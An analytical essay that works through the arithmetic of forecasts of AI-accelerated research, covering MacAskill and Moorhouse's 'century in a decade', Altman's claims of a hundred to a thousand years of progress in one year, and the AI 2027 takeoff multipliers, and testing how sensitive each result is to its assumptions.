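In the model, a century of progress takes about five and a half years. The rate of progress rises quickly at first and then levels off at about 40 times the reference rate, by which point fishing out cancels most of the benefit of each year's extra effort. Effort that grows fivefold a year doubles about 40 times as often as effort that grows 4 percent a year, so in the long run technology also advances about 40 times as fast.

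The calculation so far assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that includes physical work and equipment, with a weight of 0.3, alongside cognitive work, with a weight of 0.7. The weights come from US data showing that about 70 percent of research spending goes on labour. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, a tenfold speedup takes about 80 times as much cognitive work instead of 21.5 times. Cognitive work must also grow about 43 percent faster than before to keep up with fishing out. They allow for this by raising the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

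The conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of 1,000. In one passage the paper describes the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in its table multiply to ten million-fold, so the larger figure appears to be a mistake.

The margin of 1,000 depends on how the formula combines thought and physical work. In this formula, more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, however little equipment there is. Under the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones uses, a fixed amount of laboratory work would limit the speedup, however much thinking was added.

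MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that cognitive work could replace a lot of physical work. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could learn more from data that people have already collected, and in some fields it could replace experiments with simulations. Laboratories could also run more experiments by moving people from desk work and later bringing in robots. AI systems might also be better researchers than people in other ways, for instance by mastering many fields at once.

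These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but they don't show how much more, and the amount probably varies a great deal between fields. A better choice of experiments could save a materials scientist years of trial and error. It would help less with a question like how diet early in life affects life expectancy, which MacAskill raised in the 80,000 Hours interview, because an ideal trial would take about 70 years.

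The ten years in the forecast begin soon after AI reaches human parity, not in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that extra research effort could produce new technology only after a fixed delay of a few years, which would postpone the fast decade without slowing it. If AI reached parity in 2032 and the delay were three years, the century of progress would happen between 2035 and 2045. The forecast could therefore still be right even if technology as a whole had not visibly accelerated by 2035.

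## How the result changes with the assumed growth of research effort

The 279 years of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario come from research effort that grows fivefold every year for a decade. If effort only doubled every year, the same equation would still give 81 years. The result is much more sensitive to how thinking combines with laboratory work. If experiments are indispensable and laboratories can't run more of them, a decade may bring fewer than 20 years of progress, however much thinking AI does.

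### Solving the equation

Let the level of technology, A, and research effort, S, both start at 1. Technology begins by growing at the reference rate of 1.25 percent a year, which makes the constant in the idea production function 0.0125:

growth rate of A = 0.0125 × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Multiplying both sides by 2.4 × A^2.4 removes A from the right side and turns the left side into the rate at which A^2.4 changes:

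d(A^2.4)/dt = 0.03 × S^0.75

Adding up these changes over T years gives:

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × ∫₀ᵀ S(t)^0.75 dt

One equivalent year is 1.25 percent growth in A, so the number of equivalent years is ln(A) / 0.0125. That equals ln(A^2.4) / 0.03, because 2.4 × 0.0125 = 0.03. The result is:

equivalent years = ln(1 + 0.03 × ∫₀ᵀ S(t)^0.75 dt) / 0.03

If effort grows 4 percent a year, as human research effort has, the formula gives ten equivalent years for a decade, as it should. If effort stays constant, it gives 8.7, because ideas keep getting harder to find and no extra researchers make up for it.

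The answer does not depend on the strength of fishing out. The 0.03 is also 0.75 times the 4 percent growth of human effort, and any other fishing-out exponent would give the same formula. If ideas got harder to find more quickly than the model assumes, AI would make less progress in its decade and people would make less in their century.

The result depends on how much research effort is duplicated (the "stepping on toes" effect). With fivefold growth, an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.75 gives 218 years of progress, and an exponent of 1, meaning no duplicated work, gives 310. With effort doubling every year, the range is 51 to 102 years.

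### A decade at different growth rates

The table applies the formula to a decade in which research effort grows by the same factor every year. Its values are exact solutions, so the total for fivefold growth is somewhat lower than the 300-plus years from MacAskill and Moorhouse's simulation.

| Growth in effort per year | Growth over the decade | Equivalent years | Speedup factor at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
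| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 36 | 7 |
| 2-fold | About 1,000-fold | 81 | 16 |
| 3-fold | About 59,000-fold | 164 | 27 |
| 5-fold | About 10 million-fold | 279 | 40 |
| 10-fold | 10 billion-fold | 441 | 58 |
| 25-fold | About 95 trillion-fold | 658 | 80 |

If research effort grows 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, it is ten million times larger at the end of the decade, but the decade contains only 2.4 times as many equivalent years of progress. In the model, a year of progress is what people achieve while their own research effort grows 4 percent, and at that rate human effort takes about 58 years to grow tenfold. So once AI effort is large, each further tenfold increase adds about 58 equivalent years. Ten million is seven tenfold increases, which would add about 400 years. The actual difference is 379 because faster growth concentrates more of the decade's effort in the final months.

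As with fivefold growth, fishing out eventually stops the speedup from rising. Because 25 is five times five, research effort that grows 25-fold a year doubles twice as often as effort that grows fivefold, and technology ends up advancing twice as fast. The first century of progress takes about three years instead of five and a half.

Kurzweil's total was far more sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Halving his doubling time from ten years to five raised the 21st century's progress from about 14,800 years to 7.6 million, because he assumed that the pace of progress itself would keep doubling, whereas here only research effort does. An error of a factor of two or three in the annual growth of AI effort still leaves the result at the right order of magnitude, unless growth is very slow. If effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, the decade contains little more than a third of a century of progress.

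### If the trends don't last

All these totals assume that growth continues for the whole decade, which is a strong assumption because recent growth has relied on rapidly rising investment. The trends are also linked. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for more chips, so growth in computing power might slow too. Many technologies improve very quickly for a while and then much more slowly, as genome sequencing did after its cost fell sharply.

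*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, which amounts to several billion-fold over 15 years. A trend that has lasted this long could easily continue for a few more years, though it must eventually end. However, the recent growth rate is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

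The model can show how much it matters when growth stops. Suppose effort grows fivefold a year for a while and then stays constant until the end of the decade.

| Years of fivefold growth | Effort when growth stops | Equivalent years in the decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 times the starting level | 46 |
| 3 | 125 times | 76 |
| 4 | 625 times | 109 |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 143 |
| 10 | About 10 million times | 279 |

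Four years of growth are enough for a century of progress, because research effort is then 625 times as large as before for the remaining six years. This makes the forecast considerably easier to believe than one that requires a ten-million-fold increase. But those four years start after AI has matched all human researchers, and reaching that point might use up much of the easy growth.

The result also depends on which of the two trends behind the fivefold growth stops. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. The decade would contain about 125 years of progress if only the algorithms kept improving, and 81 if only computing power kept growing.

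### Are human and AI effort measured in the same way?

The original version of the paper states that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. This figure exaggerates the gap by dividing one percentage by another, and it also compares two different kinds of growth. The calculation counts twice as many AI researchers when better algorithms let the same chips do twice as much work, but it still counts one biologist when a human biologist gets a faster computer, a better microscope or a cheaper way to sequence DNA.

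The historical estimates have a similar gap. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by graduates' incomes. Their figure includes spending on equipment but doesn't account for the much better equipment that the same money now buys.

If better tools counted as research effort, human effort would have grown faster than 4 percent a year. Past productivity growth would then have taken more effort than economists thought, so ideas would have been getting harder to find even more quickly. Nobody has a good figure for the contribution of tools, but suppose human effort has grown 8 percent a year. The 0.03 in the formula becomes 0.06, fivefold growth gives 151 equivalent years instead of 279, and twofold growth gives 51 instead of 81. Effort would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to produce a century of progress in a decade, and the conservative scenario still exceeds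 that rate.

AI effort is even harder to measure. A model that scores twice as well on science questions or programming tasks may not do twice as much research, since a researcher also has to choose problems, notice when something has gone wrong and keep a project going for months. If progress on tests overstates progress in research, AI may reach parity later than the trends suggest, and its effort may grow more slowly afterwards.

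### When laboratories stay the same size

The calculations so far treat research as pure thought. In the version of the model with physical inputs, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine cognitive labour, C, with physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If P never changes, S^0.75 becomes C^0.525. Doubling cognitive labour then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44 instead of 1.68, and the difference grows with each further doubling.

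| Growth in cognitive labour per year | Equivalent years if research is all thinking | Equivalent years if physical inputs are fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 36 | 24 |
| 2-fold | 81 | 47 |
| 3-fold | 164 | 96 |
| 5-fold | 279 | 171 |
| 10-fold | 441 | 280 |
| 25-fold | 658 | 429 |

With fixed physical inputs, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires cognitive labour to grow about 3.1-fold a year, or roughly 80,000-fold in total. Fivefold annual growth is still more than enough. This is remarkably fast progress for a world with no new laboratories and no increase in the number of experiments run at once. It follows from the equation's generous assumption that every doubling of cognitive labour multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, however many doublings have come before.

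That is hard to believe of the twentieth, which takes effort from about 500,000 times its starting level to a million times. By then, most of the useful things that anyone could think about today's problems might already have occurred to somebody. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic alternative, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of effort. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the speed. A logarithmic rule that agrees with the original equation for small increases in effort is:

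speedup factor = 1 + 0.75 × ln(S)

Under this rule, each doubling of research effort adds about 0.52 times the initial rate of progress. Without fishing out, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, compared with about 175,000 times faster under the original rule. If effort grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level in a decade, and the decade produces about 70 years of progress at the initial rate. If effort grows 25-fold a year, the decade produces 131 such years.

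Adding fishing out at its original strength reduces the 70 years to 38 and the 131 to 53. These reductions are probably too large. Under the logarithmic rule, the 23-fold increase in US research effort since the 1930s would have produced a much smaller speedup, so weaker fishing out would be enough to explain why growth didn't rise. A fair estimate for fivefold growth is therefore between 38 and 70 years. The logarithmic rule reduces the prediction from a century to about half a century, and it is hard to tell from the historical data which rule is right.

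### Tasks that can't replace one another

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines a harder limit. It models both production and research as sets of tasks. When the tasks are essential and can't easily replace one another, the hardest ones to improve determine how fast everything grows. The paper relates this to the history of farming and manufacturing. Both became much more productive, but as their products got cheaper, they shrank as a share of the economy. Most spending moved to services, where productivity rose more slowly.

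The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments. If the elasticity is 1, laboratories use about 1 percent more thinking per experiment, so thinking keeps the same share of their budget. If it is 0.5, they use only about 0.5 percent more, so thinking's share falls. In that case, as thinking keeps getting cheaper, it takes up less and less of the budget and adds less and less to progress.

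MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, while the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones uses has an elasticity of 0.5. To see how much this difference matters, we can replace the model's equation for research effort with one that allows any elasticity and leave the rest of the model unchanged. We assume that AI provides unlimited thinking from the first day of the decade, while physical inputs stay fixed and keep their initial weight of 0.3.

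| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible research effort, compared with the start | Most equivalent years a decade can hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 18 |
| 0.67 | 11 times | 35 |
| 0.8 | About 120 times | 83 |
| 0.9 | About 51,000 times | 231 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

An elasticity of about 0.82 is enough to produce the forecast century of progress. If the true value is 0.9, progress could be twice the forecast without any new equipment. Even infinite intelligence would not quite double the pace of progress if the elasticity is 0.5. No plausible error in the growth rate of AI effort changes the result as much. An elasticity of 1 keeps economists' equations simple, but that is no reason to think it holds when one input grows ten-million-fold.

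The study of research teams that Benjamin Jones relies on supports an elasticity near 0.5, but only indirectly. Research budgets over the next few years may provide more direct evidence. About 70 percent of US research spending now goes on labour. If the combined share for human and AI thinking stays near 70 percent while AI gets much cheaper, the elasticity is close to 1. If laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on equipment, samples and trials, the elasticity is below 1.

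Money that laboratories save on thinking could also pay for experiments. If thinking became free and laboratories spent their entire research budget on physical work, spending on that work would rise from 30 to 100 percent of the budget. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum progress in a decade would then rise from 18 equivalent years to 35, if the extra money bought proportionally more experiments.

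Going further would require the physical part of research to keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this because they think AI would lead to explosive industrial expansion as well as faster research. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires laboratories, instruments and robots to increase their output by about 90 percent a year, or more than 600-fold over the decade. Factories might manage such growth for sequencing machines or automated chemistry. It is hard to imagine for particle colliders, and the number of people with a disease limits how many patients a clinical trial can enroll.

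In Charles Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the US economy, explosive growth likewise doesn't begin until machines can do the last essential tasks. AI could still compress a century of progress into a decade after such a delay, but the decade would have to start when AI and robots can do nearly all research, including the physical work, rather than when AI matches people at the thinking.

### Altman's hundred or thousand years

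Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has discussed even larger speedups. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025 mainly about research on AI itself, he considered what would happen if AI let people do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. In December 2026 he gave larger numbers, this time for science and technology in general.

EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reports Altman saying on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z that one year of research with AI could match 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress. Other accounts of the conversation make him sound less definite. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, it was one of the hosts who asked how society could cope with a thousand years of invention in a single year. Altman's reply, quoted in Sanders's *Sam Altman says the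 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), sounds more like uncertainty than a forecast. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could do things: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else".

Altman didn't define a year of progress, and the result depends heavily on the definition. The table shows how much research effort the model requires, relative to today's, if effort stays at the higher level for one year and there are no physical constraints.

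| What a year of progress means | Effort for 100 years in one | Effort for 1,000 years in one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology improves by 1.25 percent | About 5,500 times | About 2.5 × 10^19 times |
| Technology improves by the same amount as this year | About 1,200 times | About 440,000 times |
| Today's researchers work for another year, with no growth in their numbers | About 460 times | 10,000 times |

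On the first definition, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a century of progress in a year needs the equivalent of about 55 billion human researchers. According to EconoTimes, Altman described teams of up to 10,000 AI agents working on a problem together. If each agent did as much as one human researcher, it would take 5.5 million teams of 10,000 to match that effort. If AI effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level less than three years after parity.

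A thousand years of progress at 1.25 percent a year would make technology about 270,000 times as productive. People could never have achieved this by themselves at the reference rate, because their research effort would have to grow 4 percent a year for the whole thousand years, and the world would end up with more than 10^24 researchers. On this definition, "a thousand years of progress" means a very large increase in productivity, not a future that people would otherwise have had.

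The last definition is much more reasonable for such a long period. If today's ten million researchers kept working for a thousand years with no new colleagues, they would make about 114 equivalent years of progress, since each discovery would take longer than the one before. AI could match that in one year with 10,000 times today's effort. This assumes that the stepping-on-toes exponent holds for such a large and sudden increase, which is doubtful, but the claim is within the range that the model's scenarios cover.

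MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last thousand years instead, in case a century of progress in a decade turns out to be an understatement. Their examples include the printing press, calculus, the steam engine, the theory of evolution and democracy. Average incomes have risen perhaps twentyfold since the year 1000, which would take about 240 years at the model's reference rate of 1.25 percent a year. Technology also fed a much larger population, so income growth alone understates progress, but the past millennium still comes to only a few hundred years of progress at that rate.

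Whether AI could sustain this pace is a separate question from whether it could reach it for a single year. When research effort grows steadily, fishing out limits the speedup. If effort grows 25-fold each year, the limit is about 80 years of progress per year, and sustaining a century per year would require about 55-fold annual growth. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario therefore stays just below Altman's lower figure. Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade, but doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year.

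### The limits Altman names

EconoTimes reports that Altman identified computing power as the bottleneck and said planned data centres could ease it, though he also expects other obstacles. He said he expected significant advances in biology and medicine but couldn't judge how much waiting for data from the physical world would slow research. He had heard experts in these fields give widely differing predictions.

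In the model, the amount of cognitive labour required depends heavily on how easily it can replace physical inputs, which may be why they disagree so much. With physical inputs fixed and an elasticity of 1, a century of progress in a year requires about 220,000 times as much cognitive labour as today, instead of 5,500 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount is enough, and a year can produce at most 2.4 years of progress. Two biologists who agree about how intelligent AI will be could still give answers that differ by a factor of 40 if one thinks clever analysis can replace most experiments and the other doesn't.

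Altman accepts that much of the delay in developing medicines would remain. Even if AI found a drug candidate within weeks, companies would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. His more specific predictions are much more modest than a century of progress in a year. *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an interview from that October in which he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years.

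Institutions are another limit, since Altman said they might not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them. In the translation on 凤凰网, he describes a mismatch between AI, which runs on "machine time", and people, who still live on "human time". MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed 20th century illustrates the same problem. This limit affects how much people benefit from discoveries more than how many discoveries AI makes, so AI could produce a century of scientific results in a year and still change daily life fairly little.

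Faster progress might not show up in economic statistics. Altman expects AI to make things so much cheaper that GDP could fall while people's quality of life rises a great deal. If he is right, the usual measures of productivity, on which the model's reference rate depends, would be a poor way to check his numbers. Checking them would require counting discoveries or measuring changes in health and living standards directly.

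The pace will also depend on what companies and governments allow. Altman said on the podcast that he wasn't highly confident that fully automated AI research would go well for people, and that limits would be needed on "how fast and how far" it could go. He would like to keep AI from getting too far ahead of human understanding, at least until people can understand more. Such a limit would probably rule out a century of progress in a year, since few people could follow research moving a hundred times faster than it does now.

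## AI 2027: more than a century of human research in about a year

Altman's figures, like those of MacAskill and Moorhouse, cover science and technology in general. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes a comparable claim about a single field, the software behind AI (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, the AI systems of a fictional company called OpenBrain take over its research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. Two of the scenario's five writers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, explain the numbers behind that year's progress in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025).

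The AI 2027 forecast assumes that AI will be able to do all of the company's coding in March 2027. It estimates that people without AI would need 118 years of research to get from there to superintelligence, and that AI will need about one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

### Four milestones

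The 118 years separate four levels of ability:

- A *superhuman coder* does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. The company can run 30 of them for every human researcher it has, using 5 percent of its computing power.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for the whole job, including deciding which experiments to run.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance in doublings, so if the best researcher is worth four median ones, this AI is worth 16 of the best.
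- An *artificial superintelligence* is that far above the best human professionals in every kind of mental work.

For each step between milestones, AI 2027 estimates the *human-only years*, the time a fixed staff of human researchers would need with no help from AI and no additional computing power. For each milestone, it also estimates an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that equal one week with it. Adding up the multiplier over the calendar time a step takes gives that step's human-only years.

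| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | 80 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The four years apply only if the first superhuman coder is not already a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15 percent chance that it will be one.

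### From 118 years to ten months

If the multiplier stayed at 5, 118 human-only years would take almost 24 calendar years. The forecast is much shorter because the multiplier rises as AI improves. Suppose a step contains H human-only years, and the multiplier climbs from a to b by the same percentage with each human-only year of progress. The step then takes:

calendar years = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

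For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The remaining steps take 0.30 and 0.16 years, so the 118 years of human-only research take about 0.85 calendar years, or ten months. The total would be quite different if the multiplier rose along another path between the same values.

| How the multiplier changes | 4-year step | 19-year step | 95-year step | Total in calendar years |
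| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 5 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 19.00 | 23.6 |
| Jumps at each milestone and is constant in between | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Rises by the same percentage per human-only year | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Rises by the same percentage per calendar day | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their simulation interpolates the multiplier "exponentially", which could describe either of the last two rows. Their results settle the question. The simulated medians for the three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, so the multiplier must rise with progress and not with the calendar. (The first median is below 0.40 because of the 15 percent chance that there is no gap. Including that chance gives 0.34.)

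The simulated medians for the steps add up to only nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the start. The gap arises because each step has some chance of taking far longer than its median, and one slow step delays everything. The 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. One published range, which allows up to 56 years for the middle step, seems to contain a misprint. At these multipliers, 380 human-only years would take about six years, and the range for reaching the next milestone ends in 2034, so the 56 is probably 5.6.

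The last step of the forecast covers 95 of the 118 human-only years in just 58 days. Someone who accepts everything before that step would still expect 23 years of research in eight months, which would be extraordinary.

The simulation includes uncertainty about the human-only years but not about the multipliers. In *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, Jurkovic and Lifland attribute this omission to lack of time. Halving all four multipliers would double the time from 10 months to 20.

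### Why coding 100 times faster speeds up research only fivefold

Superhuman coders are fast and numerous, and each is as good as the best human programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the company would code about 100 times faster as a result. But researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run, discussing the results and deciding what to try next, and faster coding does little to speed up any of that.

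If coding took up half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect more because they think the company would also change which experiments it ran and how it used its chips.

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Estimated speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
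| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The first effect is the largest. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote the code for its next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that increasing a team's share of the chips from 20 percent to 100 percent today might make it only 1.5 times as fast. With nearly instant coding, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and would work about five times as fast.

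The estimates multiply to a speedup of 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5 and stress that it is "just a guess".

The guess lies between the results of two simple formulas. Amdahl's law gives 2, and a rule that METR (2026) uses gives 10. In METR's rule, the research speedup is the coding speedup raised to the power of coding's share of researchers' time. If coding takes half of their time, making it eight times faster makes research 2.8 times faster, and making it 100 times faster makes research ten times faster. If coding took 35 percent of their time, the 100-fold coding speedup would make research five times faster. METR's rule gives a higher figure than Amdahl's law because, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, it lets one input make up for a shortage of another.

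The multiplier of 5 may be too high because the effects in the table overlap. Smaller experiments and fewer failed runs both save computing power, for example, so a company that already runs smaller experiments may gain less from reducing failed runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had this kind of problem when they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher and got a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high.

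### The surveys behind 25, 250 and 2,000

They replaced the 417 with 25, because two other methods gave 26 and 24.

The calculation that led to 26 begins by imagining that all the company's researchers work 30 times as fast but get no more chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of their usual computing power would slow them to 60 percent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, since research at leading AI companies probably depends more on computing power. For a thirtieth they extrapolated to 22 percent, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26 percent, so the factor should be nearly 8. Without the adjustment from 60 to 40 percent, it would be 14.)

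They then multiplied the 7 by 3 because there would be 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best, and by roughly one half because near-identical copies would share the same weaknesses. The 3 came from brainstorming what the additional researchers could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the one half a wild guess.

The 24 comes from the interviews that Forethought published, in which five researchers imagined having 30 fast copies of everyone at their company. They estimated that AI would progress 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which they attribute to growth in computing power. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 as before.

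They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But the methods aren't independent, because both use a 2.5 that comes from the same eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25. They took the square root, which is 2.5, because they assumed that replacing the existing mix of researchers with the best would capture half of that gain.

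The multiplier of 250 also depends on these friends, who attributed a factor of 3.25 to *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such jumps above the best person, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If the friends had said 2, it would have risen only to 100. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would give a further factor of 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, and the multiplier becomes 2,000.

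The best researchers are quite plausibly several times as productive as the median, and AI companies pay them as if they were. It is much harder to know whether that gain can be repeated twice more above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the differences between people show no sign of levelling off at the top, and that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. These are good reasons to expect some room above the human range, but they give little basis for choosing 10 over 3 or 30.

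### How Kokotajlo and Lifland got 4, 19 and 95

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the four-year estimate by considering what a superhuman coder might still lack. It might need only new training tasks, which human engineers could build in about two years. If those tasks took far more computing power, researchers would first have to find more efficient methods, which might take five years. It could also take around five years to overcome a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing too much data to learn from. They gave each case a probability and summarized the combined estimate with a median of four years.

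They calculated the 19 years from a rule about diminishing returns. Each doubling of all the research done so far is supposed to multiply the value of the AI's research work by the same amount. They estimated that the research behind an AI as good as the company's median researcher would total about ten years of work at the 2025 rate. Getting from there to a superhuman AI researcher would take another x years, with a median of 5. The next step is twice as large in terms of ability, so it needs twice as many doublings:

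human-only years = (10 + x) × ((10 + x) / 10)² − (10 + x)

With x = 5, total research has to grow from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 more years of research. The range is wide because the same rule gives 2.3 years for x = 1 and 394 years for x = 25.

For the step to superintelligence, they used the same kind of rule with a jump 1.5 times as large. Their simulation produced a median of 95 years and an upper limit of a million, which they think is probably too high.

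The forecast is therefore very sensitive to x, which is a judgement. If x were 10 instead of 5, the three steps would take about 9, 60 and 560 human-only years. At the same multipliers, the takeoff would last 2.8 years instead of ten months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect returns to research to diminish more slowly than the researcher Tom Davidson does. They estimate that each doubling of total research effort brings about four doublings in the value of the AI's work, while Davidson estimated two in 2022 and later 1.2. At 1.2, a tenfold gain between the second and third milestones would take about 87 years of human-only research instead of 19, or 16 calendar months instead of under four. Davidson's method mostly measures the drop in resources AI needs to reach an existing level of performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it undercounts new abilities that older methods could not have reached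 with any amount of resources. They may be right, but gains from new abilities are the hardest to measure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, three of them gave a combined median of 11.5 human-only years, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected the step to take one calendar year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Dividing 11.5 by one suggests an average multiplier of roughly 12, less than half the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the start of that step.

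### A human-only year shrinks as research gets harder

The multiplier compares AI with what unaided people would achieve at the same late stage, when they would already have made the easier discoveries. The 95 human-only years are therefore not equivalent to 95 years of progress at today's pace.

The diminishing-returns rule can be used to estimate the difference. When the superhuman coder arrives, total research is about 11 years' worth, so a further year of human work adds about 9 percent. By the time of superintelligence, the total is 129 years' worth, so another year adds less than 1 percent and improves the AI by about a twelfth as much. Each step, measured in years of progress at the starting pace, equals 11 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which total research grows.

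| Step | Total research, in years of work | Human-only years | Years at the starting pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To superhuman AI researcher | 11 to 15 | 4 | 3.4 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 15 to 34 | 19 | 9.0 |
| To superintelligence | 34 to 129 | 95 | 14.7 |
| All three | 11 to 129 | 118 | 27 |

So the 118 years amount to roughly 27 years of software progress at the pace people could manage in March 2027. If software accounts for about half of AI progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, that is about 14 years of overall AI progress in one year, which is still extremely fast. The multiplier of 2,000 shrinks in the same way, to about 170 times the starting pace. These figures depend on the rule being right, but they are a better guide to how much AI would change than the original ones.

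Unlike MacAskill and Moorhouse, Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the human staff fixed, so each of their years contains less progress than the one before.

Human-only years also stop making sense as a measure at some point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say AI will eventually make discoveries that human civilization could not have made in any amount of time, which makes the multiplier for those discoveries infinite. They aren't sure how to handle this, and suggest reading a very large multiplier as a loose average over fields where AI is 1,000 times faster and fields where people would never make the same discoveries.

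### Newman's objections

In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman takes the forecast seriously but argues that too many things have to go right. The scenario's multiplier reaches 2,500 by the time superintelligence arrives. To show what that would require, Newman multiplies four improvements, each of which would be a remarkable achievement on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and running them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

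Newman also doubts the starting multiplier of 5. Software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so AI would need a much wider range of skills to automate even 80 percent of their work. Automating that much still wouldn't make research five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. And companies have to build the AI that provides this first speedup mostly without AI's help.

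Another worry is that AI is much better at some tasks than others. It may win programming contests and still handle a messy project badly. Lifland answers that AI will have to learn judgement to manage large coding projects, for instance by noticing when it is on the wrong track, and that this judgement will carry over to other work. Newman accepts that this might happen but points out that if the judgement doesn't carry over, AI will take longer both to automate research and to master other fields.

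Newman's objection about real-world experience seems to me the hardest to answer within the forecast's own terms.

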